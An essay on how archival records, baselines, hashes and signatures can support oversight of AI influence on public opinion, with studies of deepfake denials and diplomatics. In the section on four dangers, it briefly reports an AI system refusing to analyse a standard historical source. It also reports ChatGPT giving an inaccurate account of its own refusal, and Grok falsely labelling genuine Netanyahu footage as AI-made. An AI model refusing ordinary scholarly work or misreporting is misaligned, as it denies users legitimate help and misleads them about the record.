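# Keeping trustworthy records of events and human judgments for the oversight of AI

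## What counts as a record and why oversight of AI needs one

Record-keeping means making and preserving evidence of what happened, so that people who were not there can check it later. Archivists, courts and auditors have relied on it for centuries, and it is also useful for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now write, select and summarise much of what people read. To find out whether those systems have changed public opinion, a researcher or regulator needs evidence that dates from before the change and that the systems did not produce, choose or alter.

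Suppose a city council is considering closing the main shopping street to cars, and an evaluator in 2032 has to find out whether AI has changed residents' views on the closure since 2027. The evaluator can ask residents what they think in 2032, but cannot establish what they thought in 2027 by asking an AI model or by asking residents to remember.

### Why a model or a memory will not do

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models reconstruct past opinion. The researchers took questions that two long-running international surveys had asked in the same country in two different years, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. They had six models predict what percentage of people chose each answer in each year. The models often came close for one of the two years but were poor at telling the years apart. Where opinion had changed, the predictions for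 both years were closer to the real answers from a single year in 80–87% of pairs, and each prediction matched its own year best in only 9–15%. These figures exclude the quarter of questions that each model had the least information about. Naming the year in the prompt improved 20–44% of predictions and worsened about as many. Where opinion had barely changed, the models still predicted a noticeable change about a third of the time.

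It is also hard to tell which year an undated answer reflects. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that models match recent opinion better than older survey waves, perhaps because the people who rate answers during training are living today. But the undated predictions that Saha and colleagues collected were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases.

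Newer models may well do better than these six, but that would not fix the method. An evaluator can confirm that a model is right about 2027 only by comparing its output with answers that people gave in 2027, and an evaluator who has those answers no longer needs the model. The method is also circular, because the model is one of the systems under investigation. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) gives a small example of how unreliable a model's account of itself may be. ChatGPT refused Waddington's request for an image of a German soldier in 1940 but produced one for 1941. Its explanation was that 1940 is more closely associated with Nazi ideology, although 1941 was the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

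Human memory fails in a more awkward way, because its errors lean towards what people think now. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues questioned 243 Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election and asked them afterwards to recall their own predictions. Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they actually had, and Trump voters remembered predicting a fairer one. Remembering a forecast is similar to remembering an opinion, though not the same, and evaluators should worry that their memories of past opinions shift in this way too.

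Suppose average support for closing the street was 40 out of 100 in 2027 and is 60 in 2032, and that residents' memories of their earlier views have slid halfway towards their present ones. They will report an average of 50 for 2027, so the evaluator will measure a change of 10 when the true change was 20. If memories slide a fraction *w* of the way, the measured change is (1 − *w*) times the true one, and at *w* = 1 it is zero. The error is largest for the people whose views changed most. Consistent with this, researchers writing for the UCI School of Social Ecology found that the more people's feelings and views about Trump's 2016 victory or Ireland's abortion vote had changed, the less accurately they remembered their first reaction.

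The evaluator also cannot assume that the drift in people's memories is unrelated to AI. CIDRAP's *Partial recall* describes a study in which researchers asked people to recall their views from early in the Covid pandemic and offered them money for better recall. It lists a wish to conform with prevailing opinion as one source of bias. If AI had shifted prevailing opinion, memories would tend to shift with it.

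Asking residents how *other people's* views have changed is no better. Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, a blog account of research with Jason Dana, reports that attitudes to immigrants improved during the 2016 campaign, although many people believe a surge of anti-immigrant feeling carried Trump to the presidency. We can know this only because pollsters asked people at the time and kept the answers.

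### Records, baselines and AI influence

InterPARES Trust's *record [English]*, an entry in an international archival research project's glossary, defines a record as a document made or received in the course of a practical activity and set aside for action or reference. The United Nations Archives use an international standard's definition, which adds that people maintain records "as evidence and as an asset". The Society of American Archivists defines a record more loosely, as stored information that extends human memory or supports accountability. For the oversight of AI, a **record** is a document, image, recording or data set made or received in the course of an activity and set aside for later use.

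A record is evidence of the activity that produced it. If a chatbot writes an account in 2032 of what the city thought in 2027, the saved account is a good record of what the chatbot wrote, but not of the city's opinion in 2027. Similarly, a fake photograph saved from a social network is evidence of what somebody posted. The archivist Geoffrey Yeo, whom InterPARES Trust quotes, describes records as lasting representations of activities, created by participants, observers or their authorised proxies. So it matters who made a record and whether they were there.

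That is a matter of **provenance**, the history of who made a record, how it was changed and who has held it. InterPARES Trust's *provenance [English]* emphasizes the link between records and the people or bodies that created and used them. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, also covers the processes that produced a piece of data. For a file of survey answers, the provenance would include who sent out the questionnaire, who deleted duplicate replies and whose server held the result. Archivists rely heavily on provenance to judge a record's authenticity, meaning that the record is what it is presented as and that nobody has tampered with it.

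An evaluator needs records of both events and judgments. The city's collision log for 2027 is a record of events. Suppose it lists 12 collisions on the shopping street, and by 2032 many residents believe there were dozens. Only the log can show that they are wrong. The council's opinion panel produces a record of judgments. Suppose a resident on the panel rates the closure 4 in 2027, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for), and 2 in 2032. The panel's record shows this change of opinion, which the collision log could not.

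The two are most useful side by side. If traffic and collisions had fallen sharply by 2032, residents might have cooled on the closure for the ordinary reason that the street no longer needed it. If the street had stayed much the same, the evaluator would look harder at what residents had been reading, AI output included. (A panel answer is in a sense a record of an event as well, since the resident did give it on that day. It is no evidence that the resident was right.)

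The panel's 2027 answers are a **baseline**, a recorded set of human judgments that an evaluator can compare with later ones to measure change. **AI influence** is a change in people's beliefs, values or choices caused by AI systems. Showing that AI caused a measured change takes further evidence, because opinion also shifts with prices, elections and people moving house.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives three conditions for saying that a person has handed the forming of a belief over to an AI system. The system's output must be a real cause of the person adopting the belief, the person must go on to reason or act from it, and their later thinking must stay in line with the original output. The paper's example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the upmarket supermarket it suggests, keeps going,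 and ends up with a social identity they never chose. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. Its conditions are stricter than the definition of AI influence, which would count a change of mind that lasted a week. The first condition can hold while the person still feels that the belief is entirely their own, so an evaluator cannot establish the cause by asking people whether AI persuaded them, just as they cannot establish the baseline by asking people what they used to think.

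### Four ways AI can weaken the evidence

The most familiar danger is fabrication. Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (2026), an analysis for Hamburg's memorial sites, examined 100 AI-made Facebook posts about Nazi concentration camps, collected between June and August 2026 with a focus on the Neuengamme camp. The still images mostly imitated historical photographs. The platform had labelled only 34% of the posts as AI-generated, and only 16% of the videos. The sample doesn't show how common such fakes are, and it presumably leaves out any that were convincing enough to pass as real. Finding aids can be fabricated too. *Important notice*, from the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents, and may do so even where the archive holds nothing.

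The same notice has to reassure readers that a reference nobody can find does not mean the organisation is withholding information. This is because of the second danger, which is that AI gives people a reason to doubt honest archives and genuine records. *How should the information profession respond to generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)?* (Lueg, Nichols and Twidale, 2026) argues that deepfakes have cast doubt on all media, so people may mistake authentic footage for AI output. A politician caught on a real recording can exploit that doubt by calling it fake, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. The paper does not measure how often this happens. *Weimer und Google fördern Projekt gegen KI-Fälschungen* (2026) reports that Germany's culture commissioner, Wolfram Weimer, and Google are already funding a project to protect archives and memorial sites, because AI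 can both alter historical documents and make real ones look forged.

People can also lose knowledge of an intact record if they rely on an AI system that leaves it out. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models about effective forest management, and all four omitted Indigenous practice, which mainstream scholarship documents at length. Another system declined to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg trial exhibit that undergraduates have studied for decades, even though she had supplied the link. ChatGPT pointed her to a reference in Goebbels' diary, which she confirmed in the source, but a later session produced the false answer that the reference did not exist. These examples come from one historian's sessions and give no failure rates, and the refusal appears to conflict with the Red Cross notice's claim that generative tools always produce an answer. Still, archives have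 begun to offer chatbots as a way to explore their own collections, so such systems increasingly affect what readers see.

The remaining danger comes from the owners of records. A publisher that does not want AI companies to train on its articles may block automated collectors, but the companies could still get the articles from a web archive's open copy, so some publishers now block archives too. The articles may remain on the publisher's own site, but the publisher can edit or delete them, and no outsider has a copy to compare. The loss is unlikely to be random, because publishers with valuable original reporting have the most reason to withdraw it, while sites full of machine-written text have very little.

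### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Cryptography helps with some of these problems, mainly alteration and false attribution. It doesn't help when nobody kept a record or when a chatbot ignores one.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. Lueg and colleagues compare it to a fingerprint. The common method SHA-256 turns any file, whether it holds one letter or a feature film, into 64 characters made up of digits and the letters a to f. Suppose a file contains nothing except one panel member's answer, the character 4, and somebody later changes it to a 5:

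| Contents of the file | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4b227777d4dd1fc6 |
| 5 | ef2d127de37b942b |

If the council publishes the hash in 2027, an evaluator in 2032 can recompute it from the file and compare the two. A match is very strong evidence that the file is the same, down to the last character, because there are about 10^77 possible values and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with a chosen hash. A mismatch shows that the file is different, but not who changed it, where, or whether the change was a forgery, since saving a photograph in a new format also changes the hash. A match doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents are true, and it isn't evidence that the file is unchanged if a forger could have replaced both the file and the published hash.

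A hash is also a bad way to hide a short answer, because anyone could hash the five possible replies and see which one matched. A council that wants to keep individual answers private should hash the whole panel file rather than each reply.

A **digital signature** is a value made with a secret key that lets others check which key signed a file and whether the file has changed since. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, the secret key 7, and the file's hash 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If the file is altered and its hash becomes 5, the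 check still gives 4, which doesn't match. To forge a valid signature for the altered file, someone would need the secret 7, which anyone can work out after splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and nobody has a practical way to split those.

The check identifies only the key used to sign, so if a thief has copied the council's secret key, the thief's signatures will pass too. A signature covers whatever was in the file when the council signed it, so if a panel member had a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, the signature on that answer would still be valid.

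Anybody can make a pair of keys and claim to be the council, so readers also need evidence of whose key it is. A **certificate** is a small file that provides this evidence. In it, an issuer, called a certificate authority, states that a particular public key belongs to a named person or organisation between two dates, and signs that statement with its own key. Browsers and other software come with a list of issuers whose signatures they accept. The padlock in a web browser relies on certificates, and Lueg and colleagues hope that readers will learn to look for a similar mark on authentic media, as they learned to expect the padlock on secure websites. But a fraudulent shop can have a padlock too. A certificate is evidence that an issuer accepted the key as belonging to the name. The issuer may have been careless, and even a careful one does not vouch for the honesty of the key's owner or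 the truth of what they sign.

Certificates also expire, often within a few years, so the council's 2027 certificate will probably be out of date when the evaluator opens the file in 2032. The signature can still be valid if the council made it before the certificate expired. The date in the file doesn't prove this, because anyone who holds the key can change the computer's clock before signing.

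## Finding out whether the public still believes authentic records

Even if the council signs its 2027 panel file, publishes the hash and keeps every certificate in order, residents in 2032 may still decide that the file is fake. If enough of them do, the evaluator's findings will convince hardly anyone. Lueg and colleagues think that deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things that never happened) have already spread this kind of doubt. Researchers can test that claim, but many of the figures that seem to support it measure something else.

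### Four things that people call trust

Suppose a newspaper prints a genuine photograph from the city archive, showing the shopping street jammed with cars in 2027. A resident who sees it has some opinion of the news in general, and perhaps another of the archive. They also either believe or don't believe that this photograph is real, and they have some level of skill at telling real photographs from AI-made ones, which they would need if nobody told them where the picture came from.

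A person's trust in news, trust in record-keeping institutions, belief in a particular record and skill at spotting fakes can easily differ. Someone who thinks the newspaper is biased may accept the photograph at once because they remember the traffic it shows. Someone who admires the archive may suspect the newspaper of doctoring its copy. A resident who can't spot fakes may believe every genuine photograph they see, along with every false one. The evaluator mostly needs to measure belief in particular records. Trust in news and institutions may affect that belief but doesn't reliably indicate it.

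### Trust in news and institutions

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) summarises an online survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets. After three years at 40%, the share who say they trust news most of the time fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest since the institute began asking in 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets, and by five points or more in 19. It is now 25% in the United States, and 15% among Americans on the political right.

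This is a real fall. With about 2,000 people in each market, chance alone could change one country's figure by around three points between two years, but it could not plausibly change the average of 48 markets by that much.

It is less clear what people have stopped trusting. In the five countries where overall trust fell most, ratings of individual news outlets changed much less. The Reuters Institute points to unstable politics, divisive elections and politicians' attacks on journalists, as well as a change in where people get their news. Only 22% trust the news they see on social media, so if people move there from newspapers and television, overall trust can fall without anybody changing their mind about any source.

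A rough calculation suggests that the move to social media and video networks explains only part of the drop in trust. Over five years, the share of people who use them as their main news source rose from 22% to 30%. If 22% of those people trust the news and about 43% of everyone else does, the average is about 37%, which matches the 2026 figure. Moving 8 people in every 100 from the more trusting group to the less trusting one would then lower the average by 8% of the 21-point gap between the groups, or about 1.7 points over the five years. Trust fell by 3 points in one year.

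The survey's questions on misinformation and AI are slightly more relevant to the evaluator's problem. They show that 62% of people worry about what is real and what is fake online, up four points in a year. The increase was at least four points in every Western European market and reached nine in Belgium. The institute links it to deepfakes and low-quality AI content, among other causes. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10% of people, but only 20% of people trust the answers, and 6% do in Britain.

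These are measures of worry and of trust in chatbots. A worried reader may check photographs more carefully and still believe the genuine ones. A resident who doubts a chatbot's account of what the city thought in 2027 is sensible, and may therefore be more willing to look at the panel's file.

The Reuters Institute cites research that found a long international decline in trust in governments and political parties, with a notable drop for parliaments after the 2008 financial crisis. The Edelman Trust Barometer, another international survey, recorded a net fall of 16 points this year in trust in national government leaders. These findings concern political institutions and leaders, and people who distrust them may still trust an archive or a land registry.

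The Reuters Institute has asked similar samples the same question about news every year since before convincing AI fakes were common. An evaluator would want a similar series for archives, official statistics and authentic images, but neither the institute's survey nor any of the experiments on false denials supplies one. Such a series is most likely to exist for official statistics, because some statistical offices poll the public about confidence in their figures. Those polls don't measure belief in images, though, and a resident could trust the unemployment rate and still think that a photograph of a traffic jam was fake. Without earlier measurements, nobody can say whether belief in authentic images has fallen, risen or stayed the same.

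### Why skill at spotting fakes is a poor guide

Tests of people's ability to spot fakes are much easier to find, and the results are not encouraging. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), which describes a 20-picture online test, reports that people in recent research did only slightly better than guessing. Its authors suspect that most people overrate themselves because they remember their correct guesses and don't notice many of the times they were fooled. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on images as legal evidence, finds the research more mixed. In one study it reviews, people recognised AI-made artworks with moderate accuracy. In another, people were much worse at spotting AI content than they thought.

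Even a perfectly reliable accuracy score would not reveal whether people still believe genuine images. Suppose two groups of residents each look at 50 genuine photographs and 50 fakes:

| Group | Genuine photographs believed | Fakes believed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Suspicious | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Both groups are as accurate as a coin toss, but the suspicious group rejects four out of five genuine photographs. If the city moved from the first row to the second between 2027 and 2032, its accuracy score would not change. A researcher looking for a loss of trust needs to know how many genuine photographs people accepted as real in each year.

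Some loss of belief would also be reasonable. If a resident cannot tell real from fake by looking, and 1 in 100 pictures of the street is fake, they should be 99% confident that any one of them is real. If AI raises the share of fakes to 20 in 100, their confidence should fall to 80%, even for the genuine pictures. Telling people to be more trusting would only make them easier to fool, so the remedy would be better evidence about where each picture came from.

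### Experiments with false denials

Experiments on the liar's dividend come closer to measuring belief in a particular record. Researchers show people genuine evidence of something embarrassing and then have the person responsible call it fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five such studies, run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. All five studies used written reports, and two also used short videos of the remarks. In four of the studies, the politician either stayed silent or claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim appealed to uncertainty about what is true, and the other attacked the politician's opponents to rally supporters. Participants rated their support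 for the politician, their belief in the story and their trust in the media.

The false claims were effective against written reports. Across the four studies, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and the attack on opponents by 0.21. Effects of about 0.2 count as medium in political psychology. In the first study, 44% of people who read the report and no denial were opposed to the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial. Even members of the other party became slightly less opposed.

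The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of the four tests produced a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians attacked their opponents in the November 2022 study. That study took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been high. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also dropped from 22% to 8% since the first study. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered, if either did.

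The difference should not be attributed entirely to the persuasive power of video, because a politician facing a written report only had to say it was false, while one facing a video had to claim it was a deepfake, which is harder to believe. The fieldwork also ended before the public had easy access to tools for making realistic video, so a 2022 result about what people find too hard to fake may have soon become outdated.

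The success of misinformation claims against written reports has little to do with AI, because politicians have always been able to deny what newspapers print. One of the five studies compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, and found no significant difference in support. As Schiff and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that liars do no better today than in the past. It could also mean that plain denials have become more effective too, which their study could not test.

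The politicians also did not always gain by making people disbelieve the evidence. In three studies, the denials had no significant effect on belief in the story. The researchers then tried a clearer question, which quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had said it. When the politician stayed silent, 44% of people believed it, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. So the denials probably do reduce belief in written reports, but the finding depends on the wording of the question. Some people may have accepted that the politician said it and warmed to the politician anyway.

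The researchers had also expected the lies to damage trust in the media, but they found no significant damage in the four studies that compared a lie with silence. There may have been little trust to lose, since only 23–33% of the people who saw no denial trusted the media. In the remaining study, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim of misinformation than after an apology. But an apology confirms that the journalists were right, so it may have raised trust in the media without the lie lowering it.

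Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that video is safe from false denials. They noted that half of the videos in the American studies were somewhat familiar to viewers, and people tend to believe things they have come across before. At the start of 2024 they ran an online experiment in Germany, with 182 participants left after they had removed careless ones. Most were students. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians speaking with a slur, and imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake, both of which the researchers had written. These were the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

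| Rating | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Clip technically manipulated, politician A | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Clip technically manipulated, politician B | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Politicians who lied were rated 1.22 points higher on leadership than those who apologised, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. Because this compares a lie with a confession, the gap is less alarming than it looks next to the American results. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits to it, which would lower most people's opinion of their leadership whether or not deepfakes existed.

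If viewers would have given a silent politician a 4.2, the lie gained almost nothing and the apology lowered the rating by 1.2 points. If they would have given a silent politician a 3, the lie raised the rating by the full 1.2. The experiment had no silent politician, so we don't know which is closer to the truth.

Grohmann and colleagues estimated how much of the gap came from viewers believing the clip was fake. The manipulation rating was 0.94 points higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology, and each extra point was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 points, a sixth of the total gap. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned which statement viewers read, but not whether they believed the clip was fake. Viewers who had warmed to the politician may have been more willing to believe it was. The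 apology also implied that the clip was real, so some of the 0.94-point difference may come from viewers whom the apology reassured.

Even after politician A had apologised for what was in the clip, viewers gave an average rating of 4.09 in the table when asked whether it had been manipulated, where 4 meant undecided. They may already have been suspicious of any embarrassing video in 2024, or the definition of deepfakes that came with the question may have made them suspect manipulation.

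The German experiment found no difference in media trust between the two groups. This doesn't add much to the American finding, because a study of 182 people could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more. People who thought the clip was fake trusted the media slightly less, but their distrust may have come first.

Grohmann and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that being aware of the threat of misinformation can make people doubt accurate information. If so, warnings about deepfakes may cause some of the doubt that people blame on deepfakes themselves.

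### A genuine broadcast that people called fake

These participants were all answering researchers' questions, but in March 2026 people doubted genuine footage without being asked. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and rumours were spreading that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been hurt or killed. The American fact-checkers at PolitiFact describe a video posted on 11 March, probably made with AI, that shows a man resembling Netanyahu lying on a mound of rubble. The next day, Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the attack on Iran. Social media users shared a screenshot in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, and claimed that he was dead and the briefing was AI-generated.

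The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) reports that the clip drew millions of views and that Newsweek checked the longer broadcast and found five fingers. The apparent sixth was a bulge at the edge of the palm. Independent evidence also showed that the briefing had happened. Tuquero's *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* lists the government's live broadcast among its sources, along with news reports from Reuters, Bloomberg and Al Jazeera.

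BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, also told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself ordering coffee and holding up both hands so people could count his fingers. NDTV's *Israeli PM Netanyahu released a video ordering coffee amid death rumors* reports that Grok called that video a deepfake too.

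This case shows AI adding to doubt about an authentic record in several ways at once. A fake video helped the rumour spread. People who knew that image generators used to get hands wrong had a reason to reject a real hand, and Grok gave the same wrong answer to anyone who asked it. Strictly speaking, this was not a liar's dividend, because the man in the video was the one insisting that it was real.

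The number of views doesn't show how many people believed the claim, and some viewers surely watched out of amusement. One episode also can't show that such doubts have become more common. Schiff and colleagues recall that in 2017 Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as fake photos, and that in Gabon a claim that a video of the president was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup. Defendants can also try to dismiss evidence as fake in court, as *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes for international criminal trials.

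### Why a count of fact-checks doesn't show how common fakes are

How much doubt is reasonable depends on how many fakes are in circulation. *What's the harm?* (2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. This figure doesn't measure how common fakes are in circulation, because fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, that could do harm and that they have some way to check, and they ignore almost everything else.

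Suppose that 1 in 100 posts on a social network contained an AI fake. Fakes would make up a quarter of all fact-checks if each were about 33 times as likely as any other post to be checked. That is quite possible, since most posts make no claim that anybody could check. The true share of posts containing fakes could just as well be 1 in 1,000 or several in 100, and fakes could still make up a quarter of fact-checks.

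AI fakes can also make up a larger share of fact-checked claims while their number stays the same. If fact-checkers examine 20 AI fakes and 180 other claims one year, and 20 AI fakes and 60 other claims the next, the share rises from 10% to 25%.

For its report *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact worked with the University of Westminster to examine 112 pieces of misinformation made or altered with AI. People in Britain saw these tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of them to be substantially misleading. They thought that 46 of the 112 could contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to somebody's health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. They describe the collection as a snapshot and do not claim it is exhaustive.

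They add that the 94 misleading items gave the public more reason to distrust information. That may be true, but a collection of only false items contains no evidence about whether people still believe true ones.

### How strong the case for erosion is

Strong evidence shows that trust in news fell in 2026, though a single drop after three flat years is not yet a trend. There is only weak evidence that people believe authentic records less than they used to, because the earlier measurements are missing. The experiments show that a false denial can shake some people's belief in a genuine record, but not that it works better now than it did ten years ago. The difference between the American and German results is not good evidence that video has become easier to deny since 2022, because the studies used different clips and questions and compared the lie with different alternatives.

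AI has probably played a small part in the fall in trust in news. In the United States, trust fell by five points in a year when the use of chatbots for news did not grow, and trust in parliaments was declining long before deepfakes existed. AI has probably had some effect, since worry about fakes has risen quickly in Western Europe, but nobody has yet separated that effect from other causes.

The link to AI is much clearer in disputes over particular recordings. Few people would have thought to count a prime minister's fingers to judge whether a recording was real before image generators became known for getting fingers wrong. It is still unknown how often people challenge authentic recordings in this way, or how many others they persuade.

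The city council could test at little cost whether its own residents still believe authentic records. In 2027 it could show half of its panel a genuine photograph from the archive, and show the other half the same photograph with a comment calling it an AI fake. In 2032 it could repeat the test with a similar photograph that nobody had seen before. Suppose belief fell from 90% to 80% among residents shown only the photograph, and from 80% to 50% among those also shown the comment. The damage from a false denial would have grown from 10 points to 30. The evaluator would then know that residents had become more doubtful and easier to persuade that a genuine photograph was fake, and could start to look for the cause.

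## Deciding what must be proved about a record

Showing residents a genuine photograph is a useful test of belief only if the council can prove that the photograph is genuine. The same goes for the panel's 2027 answers. "Genuine" can mean that the council really made the record, that nobody has changed it since, or that its contents are true, and each claim needs different evidence. Archivists have been learning to distinguish these claims for more than three centuries.

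### From charters to custody

Ancient law treated a document as authentic if it was kept in the proper place, such as a temple, a treasury or a public archive. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, in *Diplomatics* (1989), describes how people abused this rule by taking forgeries to records offices to give them authority. In the sixth century, Justinian's code introduced some practical rules for recognising forgeries, but they covered only the outward form of documents from that time.

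A method for judging older documents came out of a quarrel between religious orders. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck set out principles for judging old parchments and used them to declare a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery. This cast doubt on all the charters of the Merovingian dynasty, most of which were in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He sorted about 200 documents into broad groups and examined their material, ink, script, punctuation, abbreviations, set phrases and seals. According to Epoch Magazine, Mabillon admitted that some of the disputed documents were false but refused to reject the rest.

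His book founded **diplomatics**, the study of how documents come into being, what form they take, and how they relate to their makers and to the facts in them. To test a suspect document, a diplomatist can study undisputed documents from the office that supposedly issued it, learn that office's habits, and look for differences.

Suppose somebody produces a letter from the council's transport department, dated 4 May 2027, promising shopkeepers that the street will never close to cars. The layout is right, and the letter has a reference number, TR/0412, as all the department's letters do. But the letterhead reads "Streets and Transport", a name the council adopted in 2029, which is an error of form. A more careful forger would get the letterhead right but might still get the procedure wrong. The department enters every outgoing letter in a register, which lists TR/0412 as a reply about a broken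 parking meter. The promise would also have needed a committee vote, and the minutes for that spring don't record one.

An oddity in a record isn't always a sign of forgery. In the nineteenth century Julius Ficker noticed documents whose dates did not fit the places where they were issued. He realised that a document could be written at a different time from the ruler's act it recorded.

A record's form is also much easier to fake than it was in Mabillon's day. A language model that has seen fifty of the department's letters can imitate their layout and phrasing, so an evaluator in 2032 should give more weight to procedure. A forged letter would not match the register and the minutes unless the forger altered those too.

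Hilary Jenkinson, who eventually ran Britain's Public Record Office, emphasized what happens to a record after it is made. His *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) became the founding English text on archives. Eastwood explains in *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes* (2004) that Jenkinson tied authenticity to continuous custody by the body that created the records and its legitimate successors. That body needs its records for its own business, so it has an interest in protecting them from tampering.

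Jenkinson's cautionary example was an early seventeenth-century account book with an entry that scholars had used to date a Shakespeare play. He thought the evidence would have been unimpeachable if the book had not passed into the keeping of a "Shakespeare enthusiast", whom some people suspected of inventing the entry. The book almost certainly came from the Revels Office, part of the royal household. The National Archives' *Record revealed* describes the office's accounts for 1604–05, which the Master of the Revels submitted for audit and which list performances of *The Merchant of Venice* by "Shaxberd". Doubts about these accounts arose in the nineteenth century. According to The National Archives' catalogue entry, *Master of the Revels, plays performed*, research published in 1925 proved them genuine. A gap in custody is therefore only a reason to examine a record more closely, which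 can take decades.

Jenkinson also valued impartiality. He argued that people who write records in the course of business are thinking about the business and do not intend to mislead later historians. The city's collision log is more or less impartial in this sense, but the opinion panel is not, because the council collects the answers partly to allow comparison with later ones, and officials who favour the closure know that. An evaluator will therefore want better evidence of how the council ran the panel than of how it kept the log.

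The Society of American Archivists notes that T. R. Schellenberg rejected unbroken custody as an unworkable standard for the National Archives of the United States, though he still thought an archive needed custody of whatever it took in.

### Six terms and three awkward cases

Digital records made the old tests harder to apply, because anyone with access can change a file without leaving a visible mark. In 1999 Duranti and an international team began InterPARES, a research project on how to keep electronic records authentic permanently. They first had to agree on terms, since archivists, lawyers and computer scientists used the same words for different things. InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) and Duranti's *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* (2001) define five of the terms in this table. The definition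 of accuracy comes from a contributor to the international records standard, whom Duncan quotes in *Authenticity or Bust* (2009).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record is what it claims to be and is free from tampering and corruption |
| Identity | The attributes that distinguish the record from all others, such as its author, addressee, dates, subject and links to related records |
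| Integrity | The record is complete and unaltered in all essential respects |
| Reliability | How far people can trust the record as a statement of fact, which depends on how its maker produced it |
| Accuracy | The contents are factually correct |
| Authentication | A declaration, by someone with the authority to make it, that the record is authentic at a particular moment |

To show that a record is authentic, an archive must establish the record's identity and integrity. Authentication is only a statement that someone has established them. The InterPARES researchers compared a digital signature to a medieval ruler's seal. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, MacNeil accepts that signatures can support authentication but does not think they are enough to maintain authenticity over time. Signatures also become less reliable as they age.

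These distinctions matter most when a record passes one test and fails another. Suppose an officer who wants a street closed writes a memo in January 2028 telling the council that the street had 30 collisions in 2027, though the officer knows the log lists 12. The memo is authentic, because the officer did write it then and nobody has changed it since, but it is inaccurate. Its reliability depends on the council's procedure. If officers could put any figures they liked in a memo, nobody should have relied on it. If a colleague had to check every figure against the log and missed this one, the memo came from a fairly reliable process but was wrong. The evaluator should keep the memo in either case, because it is excellent evidence of what the officer told the council.

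Suppose a campaigner forges a letter from the chief of police that gives the correct figure, 12. The letter is accurate but inauthentic, because its identity is false: the chief of police had nothing to do with it. The file may well be unchanged since the campaigner made it, and a hash made that day would still match. The figure is right only because the campaigner copied it from the log, so the letter adds no evidence.

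When fire or war destroyed a medieval landowner's charter, the owner could lose the rights it proved, so some owners made replacements with the same contents. In her 1989 article, Duranti called such a replacement legally and diplomatically false but "historically authentic", because its contents were true. The later InterPARES usage is less confusing. Kastenhofer (2015) gives the archival position that the truth of a record's contents is a matter of reliability and has no bearing on authenticity.

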